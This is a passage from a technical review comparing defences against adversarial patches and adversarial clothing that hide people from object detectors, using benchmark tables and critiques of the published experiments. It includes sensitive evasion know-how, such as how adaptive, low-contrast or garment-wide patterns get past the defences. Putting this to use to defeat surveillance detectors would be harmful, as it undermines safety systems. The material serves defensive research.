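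These rates match three successful attacks in 132 photographs for PAD and three in 138 for SAC, so the two defences may have failed equally often. The attacks probably had a low success rate even without a defence. The patches produced their target object in only 11% of cases when Braunegg and colleagues ran their own Faster R-CNN on all of APRICOT.

A falling ASR also doesn't prove that a defence has found the patch. According to Jing and colleagues, Jedi lowered ASR on APRICOT even though it failed to locate the patches, because its autoencoder resizes the image. Masking too much of the image doesn't worsen a defence's result in this test either, because the patches rarely cover anything the detector is supposed to find.

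For a second test, the team printed six natural-looking patches and three from the method of Thys and colleagues, then filmed people holding them in five indoor and outdoor scenes. Because light, distance and angle strongly affect the attack, the team kept only the 1,100 images in which it worked relatively well. PAD restored the detection of people better than Jedi did, and SAC made no difference. The comparison did not include LGS or NAPGuard.

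### Two tests in which PAD covered people

Zheng and colleagues ran the phone test for their benchmark with 30 printed patches and an iPhone 16 Pro. They took 540 frames at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side and at five light levels. That averages 18 frames per patch, too few to photograph every patch at several angles for each of the 15 combinations of distance and light.

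LGS and NAPGuard continued to work, but PAD fell from second place in the digital test to behind many of the other defences. Its masks still covered the patches, but they often covered the people too, so the victim model missed those people.

Wang and colleagues found the same fault in an independent test. They printed a 28 by 28 centimetre patch made with Thys and colleagues' method and filmed volunteers wearing it from 1 and 3 metres away. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged from the published results for five victim models. Lower is better.

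| Defence | 1 metre | 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 21.3 |
| SAC | 26.7 | 21.3 |
| LGS | 17.6 | 14.9 |
| PAD | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Jedi | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| APEX | 2.8 | 1.2 |

PAD more than halved the ASR. Jedi reduced it far more, although it had been one of the weaker defences in the digital benchmark. The setting probably helped Jedi, because most of these recordings show a plain white shirt in a hallway. Little else in such a scene is as busy as the patch, so Jedi's entropy measure should work best there. Clothing also affected APEX. When the volunteers wore black, striped or checked clothes, the ASR against it was 4.0%, 6.3% and 7.0% respectively, compared with 1% to 4% in the main tests. Wang and colleagues call this effect limited, but checked shirts are common.

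LGS worked well in the phone test but only moderately here. Zheng and colleagues gave LGS a different repair step, which could explain some of the gap, but the patches, cameras and victim models also differed.

### Why the tests disagree about PAD

The choice of images probably explains much of the disagreement. A defence might recover 80% of the people hidden by a patch but also cover 20% of the people the detector would have found anyway. If the patch hides 90 of 100 people, the defence raises the number found from 10 to 80. If the patch hides 20, the detector finds 80 people with or without the defence, and if it hides 10, the defence lowers the number found from 90 to 80.

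Jing and colleagues selected images in which the attack worked, so PAD's mistakes on visible people had little effect on its results. Those mistakes mattered much more in the test by Wang and colleagues, where the attack failed more than 70% of the time without any defence. The phone test also included many weak attacks, with person AP rising from 60% to 85% as the distance increased. Selected images test how well a defence copes with a working patch, while unselected ones are closer to what an operator would experience.

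The scenes may also matter. PAD keeps the highest fifth of every combined map. When one person stands in front of a bare wall, that fifth can include most of the person, and SAM then supplies a segment that matches the person's outline exactly. In a crowded street, other busy areas can fill part of that fifth. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by photographing the same people and patches against different backgrounds.

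Distance also limits detection. The clean-up steps that Jing and colleagues describe remove regions narrower than about 3.75% of the image's shorter side. A typical phone camera captures a scene about 1.4 times as wide as it is far away. In a landscape photograph, a patch 28 centimetres wide would therefore fall below that width when it is between 7 and 10 metres away, depending on the image's aspect ratio.

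Losing the signal at a distance may not matter much if the attack fails at about the same distance, because a detector only has to find patches that still work. Distance and steep angles weaken both the attack and the signal. In the phone test, the defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, presumably because a patch is most effective when seen from the front.

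Zheng and colleagues found that attacks became stronger and defences weaker as the light dimmed. Wang and colleagues found that light had little effect over a wide range. On YOLOv3 at 3 metres, the attack success rate with APEX was 1.9% in a hallway at 200 lux and 3.2% outdoors at 10,000 lux. But they tested each light level in a different place, so the background changed too. In near-darkness, APEX failed to detect patches that people also struggled to see.

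### Depth as a physical cue

Photography also adds information that a pasted patch lacks, because a printed patch has a position in the scene, often in front of whatever it covers. In *Adversarial Patch Detection*, Bunzel and Hamborg (2024) combine this cue with entropy. They fine-tune a monocular depth network to pick out regions that have high entropy and lie in front of an object. Such a network estimates the distance of every pixel from a single photograph, using cues such as perspective, familiar sizes and overlap between objects.

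Combining entropy and depth makes sense because the two cues produce different false alarms. A hedge has high entropy, but much of it lies at a similar depth, while a plain cardboard box in front of a wall stands out in depth but has low entropy. A bush in front of a house would still satisfy both conditions.

The method found 77.5% of the patches in APRICOT's test set. If that rate counts photographs, the method missed about 196 of the 873. All 873 contain a patch, so the test can't measure false alarms, and Bunzel and Hamborg report no false-alarm rate for clean images. The victim model stays unchanged, but the patch finder is a fine-tuned network rather than a fixed formula.

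It is also unclear how much of the 77.5% comes from depth. APRICOT's patches are printed on card about 0.4 millimetres thick. If the card lies flat on a table or a wall, no ordinary camera can detect a step in depth at its edge, and the network has to rely on entropy or the patch's appearance. The same applies to a pattern printed directly on a shirt, which has no step at all. A card held up or leaning against something does have a detectable step. Comparing detection rates for flat and free-standing cards would separate the effect of depth from that of the other cues.

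The estimated depth can be wrong, because the network infers it from the same photograph that contains the patch. *APARATE* (2023) describes a patch against monocular depth networks that makes an entire object disappear from the depth map, whereas earlier patches changed the estimate only in the area they covered. A stereo camera or a laser scanner should be harder to fool with a printed pattern because it measures distance more directly, but it would still measure no useful change in depth at the edge of a flat sticker.

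## Whether an attacker can remove the signal

An attacker can deliberately weaken the signal by making the patch resemble an ordinary picture or by optimising it against a known defence. Printing, distance and dim light also weaken the signal, even when the attacker doesn't intend it. Spreading the pattern over a whole garment leaves the signal in place but removes the plain surroundings that make a patch stand out.

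### Natural-looking patches and high frequencies

Most defences do worse on natural-looking patches. Wu and colleagues attribute this to such patches having about as much fine detail, and so high-frequency content, as the scene around them. As direct evidence, they compared the frequency content of clean images, images with the patch of Thys and colleagues, and images with patches from GNAP, which uses an image generator. At high frequencies, the GNAP images were closer to the clean images than those with the Thys patch were.

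The idea comes from research on other attacks. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), the gap in accuracy between clean and attacked images grew as a filter let through progressively higher frequencies. Wu and colleagues assume that patches behave the same way. This is less obvious for a patch that has to work at several sizes and distances, because fine detail disappears first as the patch gets smaller in the image.

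Their results for individual patches don't consistently depend on whether the patch looks natural or noisy either. The baseline detector had an AP of 68.0% on natural-looking GNAP patches, but only 59.9% on AdvCloak and 42.1% on AdvTshirt, neither of which looks natural. The sharpening step in their training, which is meant to help with natural-looking patches, also raised the AP on AdvCloak to 91.2%.

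Zheng and colleagues reject the explanation. They compared frequency histograms for five attack methods, two of which produce natural-looking patches, and found little difference at high frequencies. They argue instead that natural-looking patches come from a different data distribution, meaning that they look different overall from the patches defenders usually see.

Their measure of this is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the averages and the spread of these features between two groups of images. For a single feature with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

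FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If one group averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3, the distance is (5 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² = 13. The full version also compares how the features vary together. The three ordinary methods had similar scores, while the two natural-looking ones were further away.

This is weak evidence for a cause. Only two of the methods make natural-looking patches, so anything else that sets those two apart from the rest would produce the same result. The FID usually uses 2,048 features from the network, and describing how they vary together takes about two million numbers, which can't be estimated reliably from a benchmark with 94 patches. Pasting each patch into 1,000 photographs doesn't increase the number of patches. The FID also doesn't exclude frequencies as the cause, because the network's features respond to fine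 texture too.

The effect of a patch's distance also depends on which images it is measured from. A detector trained on patches should fail when a new patch is far from its training patches, while an autoencoder trained on clean images should fail when the patch is close to clean images. Describing natural-looking patches as "distant" therefore cannot explain both failures.

Retraining provides better evidence, because more examples would not help a detector if natural-looking patches were indistinguishable from their surroundings. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on their collection, person AP rose from 71.37% to 85.71% against DM-NAP, which makes natural-looking patches with a diffusion model, and from 78.96% to 85.42% against GNAP. Some of the gain may be memorisation, since the same patches appear in the training and test images, but the patches evidently contain something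 a network can learn to find.

### Weak attacks leave little to recover

Zheng and colleagues point out that most defences barely raise AP against GNAP and DM-NAP, but these attacks also lowered AP much less than the others did. Without a defence, person AP was 73.48% under GNAP and 71.23% under DM-NAP, compared with 34% to 44% under the three ordinary attacks. If AP on clean images is about 92.7%, the benchmark's average, a perfect defence could gain only 19 to 21 points.

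The next table therefore shows the percentage of the lost AP that each defence recovered, calculated from the published results. The first column of figures averages the results for T-SEA, TC-EGA and the method of Thys and colleagues.

| Defence | Three ordinary attacks | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 61 | 50 | 62 |
| NutNet | 65 | 37 | 47 |
| NAPGuard | 65 | 40 | 13 |
| Ad-YOLO | 39 | 10 | 4 |
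| SAC | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| DIFFender | 27 | −31 | 4 |

PAD recovers about the same share in all three columns, so its small gains mostly reflect weak attacks. The trained detectors, by contrast, fail on GNAP and DM-NAP. SAC's masks had an overlap of 21% to 32% with the ordinary patches but only 0.07% with GNAP and 1.32% with DM-NAP, and overlap doesn't depend on how well the attack works. PAD's overlap barely changed.

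The explanation based on data distributions fits the detectors that learned from patches, but not PAD, which never learned what patches look like and loses little performance on natural-looking ones.

Even the shares in the table understate how well the defences work against weak attacks, because removing a patch cannot restore what it covered. If covering part of the image lowers performance about as much here as it did with the random-noise patch of Thys and colleagues, PAD may have recovered most of the performance that could be recovered.

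Natural-looking patches are not always weak, though. In tests by Jing and colleagues, such patches cut the mAP of YOLOv5s by almost two thirds. How much effectiveness an attacker loses by making a patch look natural depends on the model being attacked.

Zheng and colleagues left LGS and Jedi out of this comparison, so it provides little evidence about gradients and entropy. In Tarchoun and colleagues' tests on INRIA, Jedi located far fewer natural-looking patches than LGS did, although *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the Jedi paper's claim that even these patches have high entropy. In Wu and colleagues' tests, LGS had an average AP of only 5% on natural-looking patches and 9% on the others. It marked so many areas outside the patches that we can learn little about either kind from these scores.

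### Adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows the defence can optimise a patch both to fool the victim model and to avoid detection. Zheng and colleagues bypassed LGS and SAC fairly easily with such adaptive attacks. PAD and Jedi were harder to bypass, and DIFFender was less affected than NutNet.

The result for LGS is unsurprising, since attackers already smooth their patches for printing. SAC is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in much the same way as the victim model.

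Zheng and colleagues argue that high entropy is a universal property of patches, so an attacker who suppresses it to evade Jedi also weakens the attack. *Jujutsu* (2021), which describes a defence for classifiers, makes the same argument about its own detection method. Patches optimised to evade that method fooled the classifier much less often. Patches designed to survive partial masking also succeeded less often.

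This trade-off argument depends on whether any patch can both fool the victim model often enough to be useful and have a signal low enough to escape the detector. If even one such patch exists, the defence is not secure. A failed attack does not rule this out, because it shows only that one search found no such patch.

The 2021 version of *We Can Always Catch You* describes a detector that removes the pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores, which are those that contribute most to the network's output. With this defence, YOLO found the people in 46 of 50 images with ordinary patches. The team then adjusted the patches to lower these scores, and 28 of the 50 hid the person despite the defence. Grad-CAM is not a pixel measurement, but the example shows that a property found in nearly all existing patches may still be unnecessary for a patch to work.

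The team's other method, a consistency check that looks for people who are visible in part of the image but not in the whole, detected 47 of the 50 adjusted patches and 48 of the 50 ordinary ones. It raised no false alarms on 100 clean images. But the team had adjusted the patches to evade only the Grad-CAM defence, not the consistency check.

An attacker can also suppress at least one signal measured from pixels. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes ASD, a defence that blurs areas with unusually strong contrast at several scales. Patches limited to low contrast had a weaker signal than ordinary pieces of photographs, yet they still lowered the AP of a standard Faster R-CNN from 96.34% to 58.78%. Without the defence, an unrestricted patch lowered it to 36.99%, so the low-contrast patches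 kept nearly two thirds of the effect.

*IAP* (2025) describes attacks on classifiers using patches that people can hardly notice. The attacks had high success rates against six defences, including Jedi and SAC. Against SAC they succeeded every time, while the next best attack succeeded in 11.6% of cases. Patches this faint may not survive printing, but for digital attacks they are strong evidence that an effective patch need not be conspicuous.

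The trade-off therefore limits the attacker but does not rule out removing the signal. The limit has to be measured for each signal and victim model, and it is weaker when the model is easy to fool.

### Resistance and missing gradients

An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker's search works badly. Most attacks use gradients to work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. Some defences make these gradients uninformative, even though patches that evade the defences may be common.

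Entropy has this problem because it depends on how many pixels have each grey level. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves it at the same level, so the counts stay the same and the gradient is zero. An attacker can use an approximation, but if the attack then fails, the failure may be due to the approximation. Jedi's resistance could therefore come from the trade-off, from poor gradients, or from both.

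Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance partly to the complexity of SAM, the segmentation network it relies on, which makes gradient optimisation hard. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both make an effective patch harder to find, but they don't show that the defence would recognise every effective patch. An attacker also cannot match a patch to surroundings they don't know, which favours PAD. But an attacker who always wears the patch on the same jacket knows part of the surroundings in advance.

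The adaptive tests by Zhang and colleagues show how much the method of attack can matter. The table gives the person AP, in per cent, of a standard Faster R-CNN. The T-shirt patch covers more of the body than the one by Thys and colleagues.

| Defence | How the attacker obtained gradients | Thys and colleagues' patch | T-shirt patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | directly | 36.99 | 8.93 |
| LGS | directly | 24.76 | 3.51 |
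| NAPGuard | from the patch finder as well | 47.00 | 10.86 |
| SAC | by approximation | 57.72 | 35.53 |
| Jedi | by approximation | 64.40 | 27.36 |

The detector did worse with LGS than with no defence. Jedi again did well on the smaller patch. SAC came second, even though it was easy to bypass in the benchmark. For SAC and Jedi, the approximation treats the defence as if it left the image unchanged, so a better approximation might have lowered both scores.

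Evaluators can check for this problem by trying patches made without gradients, or patches made against a different defence. If those patches evade the defence when the gradient-based attack doesn't, the defence was only hard to optimise against. Another sign is that the attack still fails when the patch covers most of the object, since a patch that large should succeed.

### Patterns that cover a whole garment

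Patch detectors rely on most of the image, and most of the protected object, being free of the pattern. Thys and colleagues' patch is usually a square with sides one fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's box. For a person 100 pixels wide and 240 high, each side is 52 pixels, and the patch covers about 11% of the box. A shirt and trousers printed with the pattern cover most of the body, so most of the protected object is no longer free of it.

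An adversarial pattern that covers a whole shirt weakens comparisons between neighbouring regions, because a window in the middle of the shirt contains the same kind of pattern as its neighbours. Only the edges of the garment differ from their surroundings. Gradients and entropy can still be high enough to raise an alarm, but a correct mask now covers much of the person too. If the system removes the whole garment, only the head and hands may remain visible, and the victim model may fail to detect the person, as the attacker intended.

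*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that one printed outfit could hide its wearer from a person detector most of the time under each of nine defences, including LGS, Jedi, SAC and NAPGuard.

Their experiments with ordinary patches suggest that size is part of the reason. They tested a defence that limits unusually strong activity inside the network, and it helped against patches of the usual size. When an adaptive patch was 1.5 times as wide, the detector did no better with the defence than without it. On the person in the example, that patch would cover about a quarter of the box.

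### Spectral decomposition

ASD, the defence that blurs areas of strong contrast, uses a wavelet transform to measure contrast at several scales. It converts the image to greyscale and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If a and b are the upper pixels of a block and c and d the lower ones, the transform computes

average = (a + b + c + d) / 2

horizontal = (b + d − a − c) / 2

vertical = (c + d − a − b) / 2

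diagonal = (a + d − b − c) / 2

The "average" is twice the ordinary average, which keeps the formulas consistent. The other three values measure differences within the block, and ASD's score for the block is the square root of the sum of their squares. With brightness from 0 to 1, a block with a left column of 0.3 and a right column of 0.7 has a horizontal difference and a score of 0.4. ASD smooths the scores over neighbouring blocks and marks the blocks whose smoothed score is above 0.17.

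ASD then repeats the calculation on the averages. Suppose the image has vertical stripes two pixels wide that line up with the blocks. Every block is uniform, so the first round finds nothing. The averages alternate between 0.6 and 1.4, so the second round gives a score of 0.8. The threshold doubles each round and is 0.34 here, so ASD marks the wider stripes too. A third round covers areas of eight by eight pixels. LGS, by contrast, compares only neighbouring pixels.

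ASD blurs every area marked in any round. At coarse scales, this can blur the outline of a distant person. ASD therefore runs the victim model on four versions of the image, one untouched and three with increasingly coarse masking, and merges the detections. This suits attacks that hide a person, because the person needs to be detected in only one version. It should help much less against a patch that creates a false object, since the object can still be detected in the untouched version.

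Nothing in the mask is trained, though Zhang, Chang and colleagues chose the threshold and the number of rounds by testing them against patches. AP changed little for thresholds between 0.15 and 0.20. The full method takes 57 milliseconds per image on a consumer GPU, compared with 23 for the detector alone.

The best results, however, require a detector already adversarially trained on faint noise. Zhang, Chang and colleagues used one from earlier work by two of them, so ASD itself required no retraining. But an operator with a standard detector would have to replace it, which rules out this version for a closed model. The next table gives the person AP (in per cent) of a standard and an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack with two garment patterns. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the clothing, while AdvCaT looks like camouflage.

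| Defence | AdvTexture, standard | AdvTexture, trained | AdvCaT, standard | AdvCaT, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 29.08 | 0.32 | 39.59 |
| LGS | 3.91 | 44.63 | 4.25 | 44.10 |
| SAC | 0.25 | 26.05 | 0.67 | 40.98 |
| Jedi | 2.30 | 28.59 | 0.70 | 40.65 |
| NAPGuard | 2.17 | 27.57 | 0.43 | 41.31 |
| ASD | 15.86 | 70.08 | 4.71 | 54.64 |

On the standard detector, none of these defences, including ASD, helps much against adaptive garments. Adversarial training alone improves results substantially, and ASD adds 41 points on AdvTexture and 15 on AdvCaT. Camouflage has limited colours, which keep its contrast low and make it harder for ASD to detect.

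Adversarial training complements ASD by making the detector less sensitive to faint patterns, so many low-contrast patches no longer work. An attacker then needs stronger contrast, which ASD finds more easily. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, the combination kept AP at 88.00% or higher under all three kinds of adaptive attack. The low-contrast attack, which had reduced AP to 58.78% with ASD alone, left it at 92.71% with the combination. Pretrained natural-looking patches, which were not adapted to the defence, left it at 90% to 93%.

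The mathematical argument for the combination is weaker than these results. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that if every pixel changes by only a small amount, the wavelet differences also change by a small amount. They then conclude the reverse, that an attacker who keeps the differences small can only make small changes to the pixels. This doesn't follow, because painting a black shirt uniformly grey changes every pixel a great deal but leaves the differences inside it at zero. An attacker using a low-contrast pattern can therefore change the pixels more than the faint noise used in training does, so the case for the defence rests on the experiments.

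Those results also depend on the detector. On YOLOv8 with adversarial training, ASD averaged 57.81% over two patch and two garment attacks, 4.67 points more than LGS at 53.14%, though LGS did better on camouflage. The 10.15-point lead over earlier defences that the paper reports for ASD is over adversarial training alone.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues ran a physical test using videos of people wearing clothes designed to fool an undefended detector, with 192 frames for each garment pattern. The adversarially trained detector scored 99.01% on AdvTexture and 100% on AdvCaT by itself, so ASD could add almost nothing. On a standard detector, ASD reached 85.94% on AdvTexture but only 18.95% on AdvCaT. On the same recordings, Jedi reached 80.36% on AdvTexture and 92.85% on AdvCaT, and LGS reached 0.44% and 98.83%.
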